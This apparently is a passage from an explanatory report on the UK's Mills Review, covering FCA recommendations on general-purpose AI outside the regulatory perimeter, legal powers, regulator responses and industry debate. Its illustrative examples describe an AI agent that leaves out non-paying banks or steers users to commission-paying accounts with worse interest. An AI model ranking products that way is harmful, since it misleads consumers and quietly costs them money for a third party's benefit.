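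The first of the seven recommendations is for the FCA to consider reviewing the scale, nature and impact of general-purpose AI outside its regulatory perimeter. The review would look at how people use these tools for savings, investments, pensions, mortgages and debt, and what harm could result. Lawyers would examine questions that make classification difficult, including how the advice boundary works in a conversation, when a general-purpose tool meets the business test, and how the rules on arranging and promotions apply when a single chat goes from a first question to a purchase.

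Mills gives three possible outcomes, and each would affect the example company differently:

- **New guidance.** The FCA might explain, for instance, when a model's choice of three funds counts as a value judgment. This would be the quickest change. It wouldn't alter the law or bind a court, but it could persuade the company to redesign its fund feature.
- **A request to the government to change the perimeter.** The Treasury would then have to decide whether to legislate. Its cryptoasset regulations date from February 2026, and the new regime starts 20 months later. On the same timetable, regulations made in January 2027 would take effect in September 2028, and the Treasury would normally need to consult first.
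- **No change.** The company would still need a licence to recommend ABC Global, because leaving the law alone doesn't exempt anyone from it.

### Powers that don't depend on a licence

Mills suggests that, in the longer term, the FCA should consider asking the government for stronger powers under three existing regimes, all of which could apply to a company that neither has nor needs a licence.

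The Designated Activities Regime, in Part 5A of FSMA, lets the Treasury designate an activity connected with financial markets or products. The FCA can then make rules for anyone who carries on that activity, without requiring them to become authorised. The Treasury has already used the regime for short selling and public offers of shares.

If the Treasury designated the use of AI to compare savings accounts for consumers, the FCA could require the example company to label paid placements, keep records of its answers and tell users in fixed wording that they can't go to the ombudsman. The company wouldn't need regulatory capital or FCA approval for its managers. It would still need authorisation to recommend funds, unless the Treasury also removed that activity from the Regulated Activities Order.

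The activity would be hard to define. A definition as broad as "helping consumers with financial decisions" would cover search engines and spreadsheets, while firms could easily design around one limited to chatbots. Mills also wants the FCA to have direct powers under this regime, which presumably means designating activities itself. That would be faster than leaving the decision to ministers and Parliament, as happens now, but it would let the regulator extend its own remit.

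Under the critical third parties regime, the Treasury can designate a supplier to financial firms if a failure or disruption of its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The FCA, the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, then oversee those services. If most large banks rented the same AI model, its developer might qualify, and the regulators could examine how the developer prepares for failures.

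But the regime covers what the developer supplies to banks, not what its chatbot tells the public. The example company has no bank customers, so its failure would not threaten the financial system. Mills notes that the regime is restricted to systemic issues, and it would have to be extended considerably to help a user who was given a bad loan recommendation.

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decide for itself that a company has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Other regulators, including the FCA, generally have to go to court. Mills wants the FCA and other sectoral regulators to have direct powers under the Act.

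With these powers, the FCA could act if the example agent claimed to list the best savings accounts but left out every bank that refused to pay commission, even though comparing savings accounts is unregulated. For a company with a turnover of £2 billion, the maximum fine would be £200 million. Consumer law is less useful against an honest but poor suggestion, since a company can be wrong without misleading anyone or treating them unfairly. The CMA can already use its powers against AI companies, so the FCA might achieve much the same result by referring cases to it. Mills also recommends that the two cooperate more closely.

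### How the FCA responded

The FCA's first response committed it to very little. On 6 July its chair, Ashley Alder, thanked Mills and said that the recommendations built on the FCA's existing work, according to the FCA's announcement. Alder also said that the Consumer Duty and the rules for senior managers were helping the regulator to keep up. Two weeks earlier the chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, had argued in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026) that AI was evolving faster than traditional regulation, and that the FCA should therefore put more emphasis on competition, collaboration and awareness of risks across the whole system.

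Jessica Rusu gave a fuller response in a speech on 19 October. EconoTimes reports that the FCA was incorporating six of the seven recommendations into its current work, but does not identify the seventh. It could be the perimeter review, or perhaps the recommendation for a public-interest AI service to improve people's financial skills.

Progress on some of the other recommendations is easier to see. Rusu said that the FCA would develop its framework for agents with industry, other regulators and the leading AI labs. He also said that firms' reports of major incidents should cover significant AI failures and near misses. Law360's *FCA Plans 'Agentic' Shift To AI-Powered Supervision* reports that the FCA plans to become an "agentic regulator", using AI to automate more of its supervision, as Mills recommended.

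Rusu preferred to clarify the existing perimeter, with the help of disclaimers from AI providers about the limits of their models' answers. For providers outside the perimeter, these disclaimers would be voluntary, because the FCA can't make an unlicensed chatbot company display one just because it would be useful. The Designated Activities Regime could make them compulsory, but the Treasury would have to act first.

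Three days later, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said that the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI, despite the risks (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). If this remains the FCA's position, it has already ruled out one of Mills's three outcomes, leaving new guidance or no change. The FCA is also unlikely to ask for the additional powers soon, since they would need legislation of some kind. But Woodroffe's statement doesn't bind the Treasury, and the FCA could change its mind if it found evidence of serious harm.

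It isn't clear whether the FCA has begun the recommended review. Neither the FCA's page on the Mills Review nor EconoTimes' account of the October speech gives a start date or any findings. The timetable is also slightly ambiguous, because Mills asks the FCA in one place to conduct the review within three to six months and in another to finalise it in that time. Three to six months after publication is between 6 October 2026 and 6 January 2027. A company launching in the spring should check for results in January, but shouldn't delay its own classification until they appear.

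### Equal treatment or better enforcement

Licensed firms mostly want AI companies to follow the same rules they do. International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review* quotes Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers and financial advisers, who called for "a level playing field for regulated firms". Firms told Mills that they can't offer the kind of personalised support people get from unregulated AI.

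Their complaint is understandable. Suppose a bank wants to suggest what a customer should do with £10,000. Under targeted support, the bank needs permission, must design the suggestion for a whole group of customers, and must have evidence that it suits them. The customer can also complain to the ombudsman. A chatbot can produce a suggestion for that customer in seconds. If customers prefer the chatbot, the bank loses business because it followed the rules, and those customers are no longer protected.

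For named funds, however, the law is already stricter for the unlicensed company, because more of what it says can count as advice. Any advantage the company has probably comes from a lack of enforcement. For savings accounts, the difference is in the law itself, since a bank is subject to the Consumer Duty and an unlicensed chatbot provider isn't.

The FCA could also make treatment more equal by relaxing the rules for licensed firms. Mills suggests that if AI becomes more capable and makes fewer errors, the FCA could reconsider targeted support so that firms can use AI to give more individual help. Investment Week's *FCA's AI review welcomed as opportunity to close 'advice gap'* (2026) reports that leaders of wealth and advice firms particularly welcomed ideas for cheaper advice and new forms of guidance. Relaxing the rules might help consumers more than restricting chatbots would, but a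 licence doesn't guarantee a good tool. *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice* (Grice, 2026) reports that Rusu criticised firms for developing AI that met no defined need, excluded vulnerable customers or had overstated capabilities.

Others want the FCA to enforce existing law. Fatchett, writing in a magazine for financial advisers, questions whether the regulator is overlooking a breach of the regulatory perimeter. Parliament already requires a licence to recommend a fund, so on this view a new regime would be slow and would reward companies that went ahead without a licence. A test case could also settle when a chatbot provider is in the business of advising, which FCA guidance can't do conclusively.

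This is a good argument as far as funds are concerned. But a test case might take years and depend on the facts of one provider. Even if the FCA won completely, savings accounts would still be outside the perimeter.

### Keeping free help without leaving users unprotected

The case for leaving general-purpose AI outside financial regulation depends on what people would use instead. Only about 9% of consumers use traditional regulated advice, according to Mills. A provider that risked prosecution whenever its chatbot discussed money might block such questions for UK users. Most of those users would not hire an adviser, and some would ask people on social media.

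Even fairly simple free help could bring large benefits. If AI led people to move just 1% of the £300 billion in low-interest accounts to accounts paying three percentage points more, they would earn an extra £90 million a year. Hazeley (2026), in *Finally, a regulator is ahead of the curve on AI*, welcomed the FCA's interest in AI, arguing that AI is already getting more people in Britain to invest.

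Getting people to invest more won't necessarily help them invest better. Greg Davies, head of behavioural finance at the company Oxford Risk, told International Adviser that giving everyone "a plausible-sounding chatbot" won't close the advice gap. He thinks AI improves outcomes only if it is built around a genuine understanding of the client. His warning about quality is fair, but an imperfect answer may still be better than none for someone whose savings earn almost nothing.

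A consumer group could reasonably point out that a disclaimer informs users that they have no protection but still leaves them unprotected when the answer is wrong. Ordinary consumer law may help, although Mills cites a 2025 Law Commission paper which found that how well it works for AI can depend on the context, and that it may need further scrutiny and reform.

Individual claims also work badly when losses are small and widespread. Suppose that, because a bank pays commission, an agent steers 100,000 users with £5,000 each to the bank's account, which pays half a percentage point less interest than a similar one. Each user loses £25 a year, probably without noticing, but together they lose £2.5 million a year. Few people would sue over £25, so a regulator that can check how the agent ranks accounts would be more useful to them than a right to sue.

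Consumer groups also have reasons to want free help to continue, especially for people who can't afford an adviser. Requiring full authorisation for every chatbot that discusses savings would probably harm those people more than it protected them. A few specific duties, such as disclosing commission and keeping records, seem a better response to the savings gap. The case for new legislation is much weaker for fund recommendations, loans and discretionary trading, which the law already covers.

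### The Treasury and the Treasury Committee

The Treasury decides on new legislation, but it doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it would change the regulatory perimeter for general-purpose AI. It is prepared to reconsider other laws for agents, since it asked in its July consultation whether the payments rules suit them. The government has also appointed two Financial Services AI Champions, Harriet Rees of Starling Bank and Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds Banking Group, to advise the Treasury on high-impact uses of AI, according to JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services*. Their brief suggests that the Treasury is more interested in encouraging adoption than in extending regulation. Both come from licensed banks, which have an interest in how the law treats their unlicensed competitors.

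The Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, criticised them in a January report for a wait-and-see approach to AI that could expose consumers to serious harm. Computer Weekly's *UK regulator publishes ‘landmark’ AI review* (2026) presents the Mills Review as following MPs' criticism, though Mills had started work in late 2025. The committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 and the Treasury to designate major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties. Both requests concern the use of existing rules and powers, so the committee wasn't asking for a wider regulatory perimeter.

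Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* reports a warning from Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, that regulators must keep asking whether rules that apply regardless of technology remain sufficient as AI becomes more capable. Jonathan Herbst of the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright similarly told International Adviser that Mills was asking whether the rules need to evolve, not proposing an immediate crackdown on large technology companies. If the FCA does not publish an answer by 6 January, the Treasury Committee can call its executives to Parliament to explain why.
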